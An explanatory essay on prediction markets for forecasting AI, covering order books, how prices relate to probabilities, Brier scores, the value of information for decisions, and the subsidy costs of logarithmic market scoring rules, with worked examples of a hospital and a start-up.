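# Prediction markets for forecasting AI, and why a market's value depends on its topic

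## How a prediction market turns trades into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts with one another whose payout depends on a future event, and the price serves as a probability that the event will happen. The University of Iowa opened an early one in 1988 for that year's presidential election. Exchanges today list contracts on inflation, sports, the weather, company news and artificial intelligence.

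Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if company X releases its AI model Y by 31 March, and nothing otherwise. The American exchange Kalshi has a standard form for such contracts, with blanks for the company, the model and the date. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* requires the company to release the model to the public after the contract is first listed and before the stated date, so a contract on "by 31 March" would carry the date 1 April. A release to only some of the paying subscribers counts, but a closed beta does not. The company is the source for whether the release happened. The resolution is the final decision, under these rules, about which outcome occurred and who gets the money. Prices move in steps of one cent.

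### From listing to payout

When a market opens, it has no price and nobody owns a contract. Then Ana offers 30 cents for a Yes and Ben offers 70 cents for a No. The offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, holds the dollar, and gives each of them one contract. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, starts its markets in the same way. In the Cato Institute podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, describes this as splitting cash into two assets, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't. Because both sides pay in advance, the winner's payout doesn't depend on whether the loser can pay.

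Ana thinks the chance of a release is 40%, so a Yes contract is worth 40 cents to her on average, and buying it at 30 cents gives her an expected gain of 10 cents. She expects to lose her 30 cents six times in ten and win 70 cents the other four. Ben thinks the chance is 20%, so the No contract that cost him 70 cents is worth 80 cents to him. They can't both be right about the chance of a release, since each expects to gain 10 cents from the same dollar.

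A week later other people have posted orders too. The list of these orders is the order book:

| Order | Price of Yes | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 38 cents | 2,000 |
| Offer to sell | 34 cents | 500 |
| Offer to sell | 30 cents | 200 |
| Offer to buy | 26 cents | 400 |

Ana wants more, so she buys the 200 contracts offered at 30 cents and the 500 at 34, for a total of $230. The next ones cost 38 cents each, so she would expect to gain 2 cents per contract before fees. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 38 cents, the fee would take about 1.6 cents of her 2-cent gain, so Ana stops. Her buying has pushed the price toward her own estimate, but not all the way to it.

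Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell as the market's probability, which was 28% before Ana bought. When the gap between the two offers exceeds 10 cents, as it now does, the site shows the last trade instead, which is 34%. Kalshi's site shows the last trade whatever the gap. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces a real example from May 2025, a Kalshi market on whether monthly inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. The site showed 28%, but a buyer would have had to pay 32 cents for Yes. Only $33.60 worth was available at that price, and the next offer was at 33 cents. Readers should not give much weight to a difference of two or three points in such a market.

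On 20 March X opens Y to its subscribers. The contract expires early, and the exchange pays $1 for every Yes, normally by the next day. Ana collects $700 on the $230 she spent in the second week. She could also have sold earlier, for example at 80 cents on the day X announced the date. If March had passed without a release, the exchange would have paid the $1 to holders of No instead.

A trader can trade immediately if somebody has already left a suitable offer in the order book. Kalshi calls the person who posts an offer the maker and the person who accepts it the taker. A market maker is a person or program that always offers both to buy and to sell. For example, it might buy at 26 cents and sell at 30, keeping the 4-cent difference when it buys from one trader and sells to another. More offers give the market more liquidity, meaning that people can trade larger amounts without moving the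 price far. If nobody volunteers to do this, a sponsor can fund a program that sets prices by formula, such as Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which fixes the sponsor's largest possible loss in advance.

### When the price is a probability

The usual argument generalises from Ana's example. If a price is too low, people who know better can profit by buying, and their buying raises it. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that either the market is at least as good as the best expert, or you can get rich by betting on what the expert says. The same post lists cases in which the argument fails. Fees can make small errors unprofitable to correct. Someone who can earn 5% a year in shares will not tie up money for a year to correct a 4% error. Traders may also distrust the exchange or run into a cap on stakes. The American site PredictIt capped each person's bets at $850, but the blog estimated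 that removing the site's political lean would have taken about $85,000.

There is a harder question underneath. Traders disagree, so whose probability is the price? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which it is the traders' average. Let a trader have wealth w and believe the event has probability q, and let the price be p. If the trader is cautious in the particular way economists call logarithmic utility (every doubling of wealth is worth the same), the best number of Yes contracts to buy is

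w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p)),

where a negative number means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No balance when p equals the average of the q's, each weighted by the wealth behind it. Take three traders with $1,000 each, who believe 20%, 40% and 60%. The price settles at 40 cents: the optimist buys 833 Yes, the pessimist 833 No, and the one in the middle stays out. Give the optimist $3,000 and the price becomes 48 cents. That is an improvement if the optimist grew rich by forecasting well, and a distortion if the money came from somewhere else.

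If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price can differ from their average belief. The economist Charles Manski worked out the extreme case, in which traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have. The average belief could then be anywhere between p² and 2p − p² for a price of p, so a price of 30 cents could reflect an average belief anywhere between 9% and 51%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz respond that hardly anyone trades this way. They find that with ordinary caution, and beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price is typically within one point of the average belief. The gap widens as beliefs spread out and as the price approaches zero or a dollar. This result is therefore less reassuring for some questions about AI, on which informed people differ by fifty points, than for an election.

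*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of markets on inflation, lists the strict conditions for treating a price as equal to a probability: traders who are indifferent to risk, share the same prior beliefs, and compete with one another, in a market with no fees and enough liquidity. No real exchange meets all of these conditions. Prices may still be close enough to probabilities to be useful, but that has to be checked against outcomes.

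### Why informed traders need somebody else

Ana should have considered that Ben might know something, since he was willing to bet against her. Hanson makes the point more generally in *Issues In Information Market Design*, writing that rational people should not trade solely to bet with each other, even when they have different information. On the podcast he compares this to poker, where a player who can't tell who at the table is the fool should leave, because that player is the fool.

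Trading tends to stop in a market made up only of well-informed people, so a market also needs people who trade for other reasons. Many trade for fun, and others trade to hedge. If Y would make a start-up's product obsolete, for example, the start-up can sensibly pay 45 cents for a Yes that it thinks has a 40% chance, because the payout would arrive just when the firm is in trouble. Hedgers bring in money that informed traders can win, but if enough of them buy Yes, the price will be higher than the probability.

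Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, measured how this works on Kalshi, using 41.6 million trades. By informed traders they mean people with real information about the outcome, whether from inside knowledge or from their own research. A maker who sells to one of them loses the whole distance from the price to the settlement. Their condition for a maker to stay in business is

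s + (1 − α) × σ ≥ α × ℓ,

where α is the informed share of trade, ℓ the loss on each informed contract, s the income per contract from the gap between buying and selling prices, and σ what the maker gains on each uninformed contract because the customer overpaid. Suppose one buyer in twenty knows that Y is about to come out and buys at 30 cents. The maker loses 70 cents on that contract, or 3.5 cents averaged over all twenty. If the gap brings in 1 cent, the other nineteen buyers must overpay by about 2.6 cents each.

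On Kalshi, takers buy Yes too often and at too high a price in markets about a single company or person, which would include a market on the release of Y. Makers in these markets earn an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract. One example is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members of the fraternity bought No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. The makers on the other side still finished $29,274 ahead, because so many people without any information had bought Yes.

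A market's price can be accurate even when most of its traders are uninformed. In theory, the price follows the best-informed people still willing to trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined Kalshi's trades on the 2024 presidential election and found that the lopsided make-up of its customers did not skew the price. The study covers only one election, and Kalshi's price moved closely with prices on other exchanges, so the correction may have happened there. Profits do go to a small group of traders. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits.

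Few people trade on dull but important subjects for fun, so informed traders have nobody to win money from and stay away. Hanson proposes subsidizing these markets through an automated market maker that accepts trades from anyone. On average, the subsidy goes to people whose trades add new information to the price. He says on the podcast that traders currently pay for the big exchanges while everyone else reads the prices for free, so the exchanges offer the topics people like to bet on.

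### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how close forecasts came to what happened. It codes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the difference between each forecast and its outcome, and averages the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the release of Y by 31 March, 40% to some model reaching a stated score by June, and 20% to the passage of an AI bill this year, and only the release happens. The squares are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, so the Brier score is about 0.097. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who answers 50% to every question. A bolder forecaster who gave 95%, 70% and 5% would score 0.165, almost entirely because of the 70% forecast for an event that didn't happen.

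Squaring the error in the Brier score removes an incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely would expect 0.68 points for saying so and 0.80 for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, they would expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

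Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Three forecasts are too few to measure this. Bürgi and colleagues had more than 300,000 contract prices, so they could check whether contracts priced at 60 cents paid out 60% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still of little use. If 30 of every 100 announced models arrive on time, a forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who can separate the same 100 models into 40 with a 60% chance and 60 with a 10% chance is equally well calibrated and scores 0.15.

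### Money, play money and no trading

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold uses a play currency, mana, which it gives to new users free and does not convert to cash. Its users compete for standing instead. According to the EA Forum's page on Manifold, anyone can write a question, and the creation fee becomes the pool that others trade against. This makes it easy to open a market on an obscure point about AI, but traders have less at stake if they are wrong than they would with real money.

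Metaculus is not a prediction market, as its operators point out. Users state probabilities, which the site combines, and tournaments divide a prize pool among forecasters according to their accuracy. Forecasters don't need an opponent to bet against, so the poker problem does not arise, but someone has to fund the prizes.

The idea behind prediction markets is older than the websites that run them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who could never report it all to a planner, and that prices convey the parts that others need. He was writing about commodities such as tin, whose users economise when it becomes scarce, without knowing why. In *Idea Futures*, Hanson dates his own proposal to the autumn of 1988. He suggested opening betting markets on controversial questions, treating the odds as the best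 expert consensus, and subsidising the markets as an "information prize". The first Iowa market opened the same year. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency dropped a plan for markets on geopolitical risk after critics called it "terrorism futures" (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, *Prediction Markets*, 2004). Kenneth Arrow and 21 other social scientists urged American regulators to ease restrictions on prediction markets in 2008, and Kalshi received its federal licence in 2020.

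### What people ask about AI

Questions about AI fall roughly into capability, deployment and policy. Capability questions are about what a system can do. For example, one Kalshi contract pays if a model reaches a stated Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, before a given date. Deployment questions, such as the release of Y, are about what companies make available to people. Policy questions are about how governments and companies decide to govern AI. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract, for example, pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development of a model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

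Who has the relevant knowledge depends on the question. Anyone can follow a public leaderboard and extend the trend, whereas a small group inside one company may know the release date of Y. A pause would depend on a decision that even the executives may not have made yet, so traders can at most judge what would lead them to make it.

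## What a forecast is worth to someone who must decide

A forecast can have an excellent Brier score and still be useless to the person reading it. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's quality, which is how well it matches the weather that follows, from its value, which is how much people benefit from using it to make decisions.

The standard measure of that benefit is the value of information. It is the result a decision-maker can expect when choosing after seeing the forecast, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it. When the results are costs, the subtraction runs the other way:

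value of information = expected cost of the best choice without the forecast − expected cost when choosing after seeing it.

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction in this form and notes that this value is never negative. Someone who learns nothing useful can always make the choice they would have made anyway.

### One example in full

Suppose a hospital fears that criminals will start using a new AI tool this year to break into hospital record systems. If they do, any hospital that hasn't prepared will lose L. The hospital puts the chance of this at 20%. Preparing costs 0.3L and prevents the whole loss.

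Without a market, the hospital can either prepare, at a sure cost of 0.3L, or accept a 20% chance of losing L, which is an average loss of 0.2L, so its best choice is not to prepare.

Now a sponsor opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if the attacks happen this year. By the time the hospital has to choose, the price will be either 50 cents (a one in four chance) or 10 cents (a three in four chance). Assume for now that the hospital can trust both prices. Weighted by their chances, they average 20 cents, which matches the hospital's current estimate of 20%. They should match, because if the hospital expected the market to raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already.

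If the price is 50 cents, going unprepared would cost 0.5L on average, so the hospital pays 0.3L to prepare. If it is 10 cents, going unprepared costs only 0.1L, so the hospital does nothing. Its expected cost is now

¼ × 0.3L + ¾ × 0.1L = 0.15L.

That is 0.05L less than before, so the forecast is worth 0.05L. All of the gain comes from the one time in four when the price rises and the hospital changes its decision, which saves 0.2L. When the price falls to 10 cents, the hospital does what it would have done anyway and saves nothing.

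With a perfect forecast, the hospital would prepare only when the attacks were coming. It would then pay 0.3L one time in five, or 0.06L on average, so the forecast would be worth 0.14L. No market on this question can be worth more than that to this hospital, however many people trade in it.

The market's forecast is worth $5,000 if L is $100,000 and $50 million if L is $1 billion. The contract, the traders and the price movements could be the same in both cases, and the cost of running the market doesn't have to rise with the stakes. In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets (with Robin Hanson)* (2023), Hanson argues that a company with a lot to gain from making a decision well should be willing to pay extra, through a subsidy, for information about that decision.

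The forecast's value grew in proportion to the possible loss, L, only because the cost of preparing grew too. If preparation still cost $30,000 when the possible loss was $1 billion, the hospital should prepare for any chance above 0.003%. It would prepare whether the market price was 10 cents or 50 cents, so the forecast would be worth nothing. Higher stakes make a forecast more valuable when either option could mean a large loss. Pausing the development of a frontier AI model is one such case, since a pause might prevent a great loss but would also give up a lot of revenue.

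### When a forecast is worth nothing, or less

The hospital should prepare whenever the chance of attack is above 30%, because preparation costs 30% of the loss it prevents. Weather forecasters call this percentage the cost/loss ratio. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the American weather agency NOAA, states that each user's best threshold for acting equals that user's ratio. In a yes-or-no choice like this one, a forecast has value only if it could move the estimate across the threshold.

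Suppose the price is equally likely to move to 25 cents or 15 cents. Both are below 30, so the hospital doesn't prepare either way and its expected cost remains 0.2L. The hospital gains nothing from the forecast, even if the traders have correctly distinguished a 25% year from a 15% year.

Small movements in a forecast have some value if the decision-maker can adjust by degrees. Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, imagine a farmer who must decide how hard to work her fields before she knows how much rain will fall. She sets up a market on rainfall so that local weather experts will reveal what they know. In their model, effort x costs x² and brings in 2xy, where y is how productive the effort turns out to be. Her best effort equals her estimate of y, and her expected profit equals the square of that estimate. If she expects y to be 2, she makes 4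 on average. If a market would first move her estimate to 1 or 3, with equal chances, she would make 1 or 9, which averages 5, so the market is worth 1. If it would move her estimate only a tenth as far, to 1.9 or 2.1, it is worth a hundredth as much, 0.01. A company deciding how much to spend on security faces the same kind of choice, so it can also expect little from a market that barely moves.

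The rule that information never has negative value assumes that the user knows how far to trust it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) drops that assumption. It scores each forecasting model by comparing the expected expense of acting on the model with that of acting on historical frequencies, and the score can be negative.

The hospital can lose in the same way. Suppose the market is overconfident, so that attacks follow only 25% of the time when the price is 50 cents and about 18% of the time when it is 10 cents. A hospital that trusts the prices will prepare at 50 cents, paying 0.3L to avoid an average loss of 0.25L. Its expected cost rises from 0.2L to 0.2125L, a difference of $12.5 million if L is $1 billion. A hospital that knew the market's record would read 50 cents as 25%, do nothing, and be no worse off than without the market. Higher stakes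 increase the harm from a bad forecast as well as the benefit from a good one.

### Important topics and useful forecasts

People often treat the importance of a topic as a reason to forecast it. The arithmetic above suggests that this isn't enough. A forecast is useful to somebody if it meets four conditions:

1. That person still has a choice to make.
2. An estimate that the market could plausibly produce would change the choice.
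3. Existing forecasts leave room for improvement.
4. The new estimate arrives while there is still time to act on it.

Markets on American interest rates may add little to existing forecasts. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) found that these markets made up 85% of trading in a group of contracts that help readers interpret the news, although futures prices and professional economists already provide forecasts of interest rates. The markets do update faster, which has some value for someone who has to act that day. GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014) records Hanson's similar point that a market might not add much to a decision when people already pool their information fairly well.

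How early a forecast must arrive depends on how long it takes to act. If the hospital can prepare in a week, a good estimate a month ahead serves it as well as one five years ahead. If preparation takes three years, the later estimate can't replace the earlier one. Millner and Heyen (2017) study more generally whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when people can keep adjusting their decisions. A trader, by contrast, may profit by being a few hours ahead of an announcement. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) repeats an old result of the economist Jack Hirshleifer that trading early on facts that will come out anyway can earn a private profit while doing society little good, unlike discovering facts that would otherwise stay hidden.

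Three questions about AI come out very differently.

Kalshi lists markets on which company will have the best AI model that week, and settles them by the rankings on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. One week's ranking should hardly affect a firm's choice of AI supplier for the next two years, and anyone can already look up the current ranking. Asterisk counted about $25 million of trading in markets on AI and judged them too poor to help a firm choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation. These markets are popular, but they fail almost every condition for being useful in decisions of that kind.

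Most people have no reason to care whether company X will release its model Y by 31 March, but it matters to a start-up that must decide in February whether to lease computing power for a product that Y would make obsolete. If the start-up signs the lease and Y comes out by that date, it loses $2 million. Waiting until April avoids that loss but costs $600,000 in delayed sales, so the start-up should wait if the chance of a release is above 30%. X has published no date, so the start-up has little to go on besides rumours, and a market price in February would arrive in time for the decision. If the start-up's estimate starts at 20% and the market would change that estimate as in the hospital example, the forecast is worth $100,000.

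Even a forecast on a subject as important as human extinction is worth nothing for a decision it would not change. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters whether the human population will fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The AI experts in the study, most of them very worried, gave an average of 17%. Suppose a legislator who accepts that figure is deciding whether AI companies must report serious accidents to the government. Reporting is cheap, so she would vote for the requirement if the chance of extinction were above one in a thousand. If a market convinced her that the right figure was 2%, her opinion would change greatly, but she would still vote for the requirement.

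The forecast could be worth a great deal for another decision. If she were voting on a halt to all frontier AI development, which would be very costly, she might agree only if the chance were at least 10%. A drop from 17% to 2% would then change her vote. So whether a question is useful depends on who would use the answer, and for what.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* makes the best case for forecasting such subjects anyway. It argues that even modest gains in information, confined to plans one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. The arithmetic is sound, since a small improvement in a decision about billions of lives is worth more than a large improvement in a decision about a lease. But information that doesn't improve any decision saves no lives, however many are at stake.

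One option is to ask about nearer events that would change people's minds about the distant one. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and three skilled generalist forecasters what would shift their estimates of extinction risk, then turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight generalist forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. The researchers combined the two estimates, so an event that would change the forecasters' view a lot still scored low if it was very unlikely. For comparison, they took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

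Among questions that would settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best asked whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, whereas a popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. Quick guesses by eight people about remote events are weak evidence for the exact ratio. The study also measured changes in belief about extinction, not improvements in decisions. The legislator voting on accident reports could change her mind completely about the risk and still vote the same way.

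Hanson came to a similar view about markets. He says on the Cato Institute podcast that he first imagined markets on the subjects pundits and politicians were already discussing. After a few years he noticed that, under standard decision theory, information is valuable when it affects decisions, and he concluded that the most valuable markets "sit right next to a decision". His example from *Issues In Information Market Design* is American troops in Saudi Arabia. A government that wants to know whether withdrawing them would endanger oil supplies should ask how likely an interruption is if they leave and how likely it is if they stay, not just how likely it is overall. A pair of markets that estimates these two probabilities is the simplest decision market.

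He told GiveWell that many organisations have a department that circulates forecasts, and that decision-makers often don't know how to act on them. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a forecaster who has made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets, goes further and objects to even asking how forecasting could lead to better decisions. It argues that people should start with the problem and then see what would solve it. This is a good objection to opening a market first and looking for users afterwards. It has less force against a sponsor who starts with a decision and finds that the obstacle is a missing probability.

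### When many people use the same forecast

The hospital example had one user, but anyone can read a public price. If 1,000 hospitals each face a possible loss of $100,000 and a preparation cost of $30,000, the forecast is worth $5,000 to each and $5 million in total. But no hospital acting alone would pay more than $5,000 for it, and each would prefer that another one paid. Hanson told GiveWell that forecasts of things like economic growth help many organisations, but often no single one is willing to pay for the market.

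Users also differ. The European weather centre makes this point in ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*: the value of the same forecast depends on the user's cost/loss ratio as well as on its accuracy. Here is the original hospital market again, with prices of 50 or 10 cents, for hospitals that would pay different amounts to prepare:

| Cost of preparing | Best choice without the market | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value of the forecast |
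|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05L | Prepare | 0.05L | 0.05L | 0 |
| 0.15L | Prepare | 0.15L | 0.1125L | 0.0375L |
| 0.2L | Either | 0.2L | 0.125L | 0.075L |
| 0.3L | Don't prepare | 0.2L | 0.15L | 0.05L |
| 0.4L | Don't prepare | 0.2L | 0.175L | 0.025L |
| 0.6L | Don't prepare | 0.2L | 0.2L | 0 |

The forecast is worth most to the hospital that was initially undecided. The hospital that pays 0.15L gains from good news, because at a price of 10 cents it avoids preparing needlessly. Each hospital in the top and bottom rows would make the same choice at either price.

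A sponsor of a public market usually doesn't know who will use it, and in that case the Brier score is useful again. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains a result from the 1960s that links the score to decisions. Up to a constant factor, the Brier score equals the average loss from users' mistakes when their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The hospital market, for example, lowers the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13, and its average value across such users is half that reduction times L, or 0.015L.

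Real users' thresholds are rarely spread so evenly. For some medical decisions, only thresholds between about 5% and 20% make sense, and Flores and colleagues propose averaging over the plausible range alone. A lower Brier score can even accompany worse decisions for a particular user. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tested this with pairs of probabilities that language models gave for the same event when asked in different ways. Averaging the two always gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, yet in 3 of the 20 combinations of model and cost, the average led to more costly decisions. A sponsor with one decision in mind should therefore judge a forecast by how well it serves that decision.

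Some sponsors would rather keep the price to themselves. Tetlock and Hahn note that the farmer can run her market privately and keep the whole benefit of its information. A start-up deciding on a lease might do the same if its competitors would otherwise copy its decision.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a public price, unlike a private one, also turns scattered private beliefs into common knowledge, which people can use to coordinate. Suppose a shared defence centre would protect hospitals cheaply, but only if most of them joined. Each might fear an attack and still hold back because it doesn't know whether the others are worried. Once they can all see a price of 50 cents, and know that the others see it too, they can more easily act together.

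Nechepurenko's main real-world example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's odds of a withdrawal rose from about 19% before the June debate to roughly 50% the next day. Nechepurenko claims that donors and journalists began responding to the odds as well as to the debate, but not that the market caused the panic among Democrats. He thinks such effects occur only under certain conditions, and finds better evidence for them among political insiders than among voters.

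When people respond to a forecast, they can help to cause or prevent what it predicts, so the wording of the contract matters. In the hospital example, the contract pays if the attacks happen, and one hospital's preparations don't affect that. Suppose it paid only if hospitals suffered losses. A price of 50 cents would lead hospitals to prepare, the losses would not occur, and everyone who had bought Yes at 50 cents would lose money. Traders who expected this would sell until the price was low, and hospitals would then see no need to prepare. Tetlock and Hahn avoid the problem by assuming that the farmer cannot influence the rain. A sponsor worried about AI-enabled attacks can come close to meeting that assumption by asking about the attacks instead of the damage.

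## What a market costs, and why importance does not raise the cost

The market's forecast is worth 0.05L to the hospital, where L is what an unprepared hospital would lose in an attack. Buying the forecast makes sense only if the market costs less than 0.05L. A sponsor has to pay to draft, list, settle and subsidize the market.

Drafting means writing the rules. If the contract pays when criminals use a new AI tool to break into hospital record systems, the rules must define what counts as a new tool and how to determine whether the criminals used one. Listing means getting an exchange to carry the contract, and settling means examining the evidence at the end of the year. None of this takes longer when more depends on the answer, so a lawyer needs the same afternoon to define an attack whether L is $100,000 or $1 billion.

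The type of question affects the cost more. Kalshi can reuse its standard form for another contract on a model's release, and the developer's announcement settles it. A contract on hospital attacks needs new rules, and the hospitals may not know how the criminals got in. Paying for evidence can also make settlement less accurate. In the simulation for *The Market Is the Reward*, a sponsor supported up to 60 contracts on dataset releases. Paying a monitor for each report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeated reports and raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

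In a 2014 conversation with GiveWell, Hanson proposed markets on the share price of each Fortune 500 company if its chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million, or $2,000 per company. He suggested a country without legal restrictions on such markets, so the guess probably leaves out the cost of satisfying American regulators. Share prices are also easy to look up, which would keep the cost of settling low. For the hospital, assume that drafting, listing and settling cost $10,000 in total.

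### How a formula sets the price

Suppose the sponsor subsidizes the market using Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes it as a scoring rule that people use in turn. Anyone can replace the current probability with their own and collect a reward based on its accuracy, provided they pay the previous person's reward. The sponsor therefore pays only the last person's reward.

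Traders don't have to think about scoring rules, because the same arrangement works as a program that sells contracts. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the number of contracts the program has sold on each outcome. The program keeps a running total,

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …),

and a trader whose purchase changes the quantities from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The sponsor chooses b, an amount of money that sets the market's liquidity. Doubling b doubles the number of contracts it takes to move the price from one level to another.

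The price of outcome i is the rate at which the total rises as people buy more of that contract:

pᵢ = ∂C/∂qᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …).

These prices always add up to $1, and buying a contract raises its price. The sponsor sets the opening price by choosing the starting quantities. To open the hospital's market at 20 cents with b = $10,000, the program starts its count as if it had already sold 13,863 No contracts.

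Suppose an expert looks into the new tool and concludes that the chance of attacks is 50%. She buys Yes until the price reaches 50 cents, which takes 13,863 contracts and costs her $4,700, an average of 34 cents each. If the attacks happen, the program pays her $13,863, and the sponsor loses the difference of $9,163. If they don't, the sponsor keeps her $4,700.

There is a short formula for the loss. Taking logarithms of the price equation gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). When outcome i happens, the sponsor pays $1 for each contract sold on it and keeps what traders paid, so the loss is the change in qᵢ minus the change in C. As Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) show in *LOPMM*, this equals

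loss = b ln(final price of i / opening price of i).

For the expert's trade, that is $10,000 × ln(0.50/0.20), or $9,163 again.

No price can go above $1, so the loss can't exceed b ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the outcome that happens. This limit is highest for the outcome that looked least likely at the start. In the hospital's market, that outcome is an attack, and the limit is b ln 5, or $16,094. If a market opens with n equally likely outcomes, the limit is b ln n, which is how *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) states it.

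The sponsor's loss depends on the opening and final prices, not on the prices in between. If a gambler pushes the price from 20 cents to 40 and an expert pushes it back, the gambler's loss goes to the expert and the sponsor loses nothing. People who trade for fun therefore don't automatically reduce the sponsor's loss. *Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow* (2026) reviews designs that use trading revenue or a charge on profits to recover some of the subsidy.

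*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen, 2012) compares market-maker formulas with the same largest possible loss. Some offer more liquidity when the outcomes look equally likely and others when one looks nearly certain, but none offers more than another at every price.

### The bill for the hospital's market

The sponsor's average loss is smaller than the worst case. If the final prices are correct probabilities, it equals

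b × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / opening price of i),

where pᵢ is the final price and the sum covers all the outcomes. The sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information it took to move from the opening probabilities to the final ones. The sponsor is in effect buying information at a price of b per unit.

In the hospital example, the price moves from 20 cents to either 50 or 10. With b = $10,000 the sponsor's results are:

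| Final price | Chance of this price | If attacks happen | If they don't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | ¼ | loses $9,163 | gains $4,700 | $2,231 |
| 10 cents | ¾ | gains $6,931 | loses $1,178 | $367 |

Weighting the two average losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of about $833. This calculation does not use L. The sponsor expects to pay about $833, and would pay at most $16,094, whether the hospital could lose $100,000 or $1 billion.

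Adding the $10,000 for drafting, listing and settling gives an expected cost of $10,833. The forecast is worth 0.05L, so the market breaks even when L is about $217,000. If L is $100,000, the market loses $5,833 on average. If L is $1 billion, the forecast is worth $50 million and the expected cost is still $10,833. The start-up deciding on its lease would be about $89,000 better off with a market that had the same costs, since its forecast was worth $100,000.

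These figures assume that the sponsor stops offering trades when the hospital makes its choice. If the program instead runs until everyone knows whether the attacks happened, somebody who has merely read the news will push the price to nearly $0 or $1. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) gives the average cost in this case as b times the entropy of the opening probabilities, which here is $5,004. The sponsor would spend the extra $4,171 on information that arrives too late for the hospital to use.

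The same waste can occur earlier. *When should prediction markets be subsidized?* points out that a sponsor may pay for information that would have become public a day, or even a second, later. It recommends against keeping a subsidised market open while information is spreading freely. It also suggests a reverse Dutch auction, in which the sponsor starts with a small reward and raises it until somebody trades. The post admits that the sponsor would still overpay when the cost of obtaining the information is falling quickly.

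A market can cost its sponsor little because its prices are wrong. In the overconfident version of the hospital's market, where attacks follow a price of 50 cents only 25% of the time, the sponsor would make about $540 on average because traders would lose money on their mistakes. A hospital that trusted the prices would still be worse off.

### Who has made this argument

Hanson comes closest to stating the whole argument in *Issues In Information Market Design*. He writes that the cost of asking questions through markets "seems to depend more on the number of questions asked" than on which ones they are, and concludes that people should ask the questions that can most influence their most important decisions. The claim about cost is tentative, and he makes it in a short survey of design problems without figures or a proof.

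His papers on the LMSR support the argument about cost. In the 2003 paper, he describes sponsors willing to pay "a modest per-variable cost". In the 2007 paper, he proves that the subsidy depends on the opening and final reports, not on how many people trade. He notes that these calculations exclude the costs of computing and communicating prices and carrying out transactions.

Hanson shows that once a sponsor has paid for a set of basic questions, taking bets on every combination of them does not raise the largest expected subsidy, as long as one market maker handles them all and b stays the same. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about AI, each opening at 50%, and b is $10,000. A single market maker for all ten could lose at most about $69,000. Separate market makers for each of the 1,023 possible groups of questions could lose $35 million in total, because they would pay repeatedly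 for the same information.

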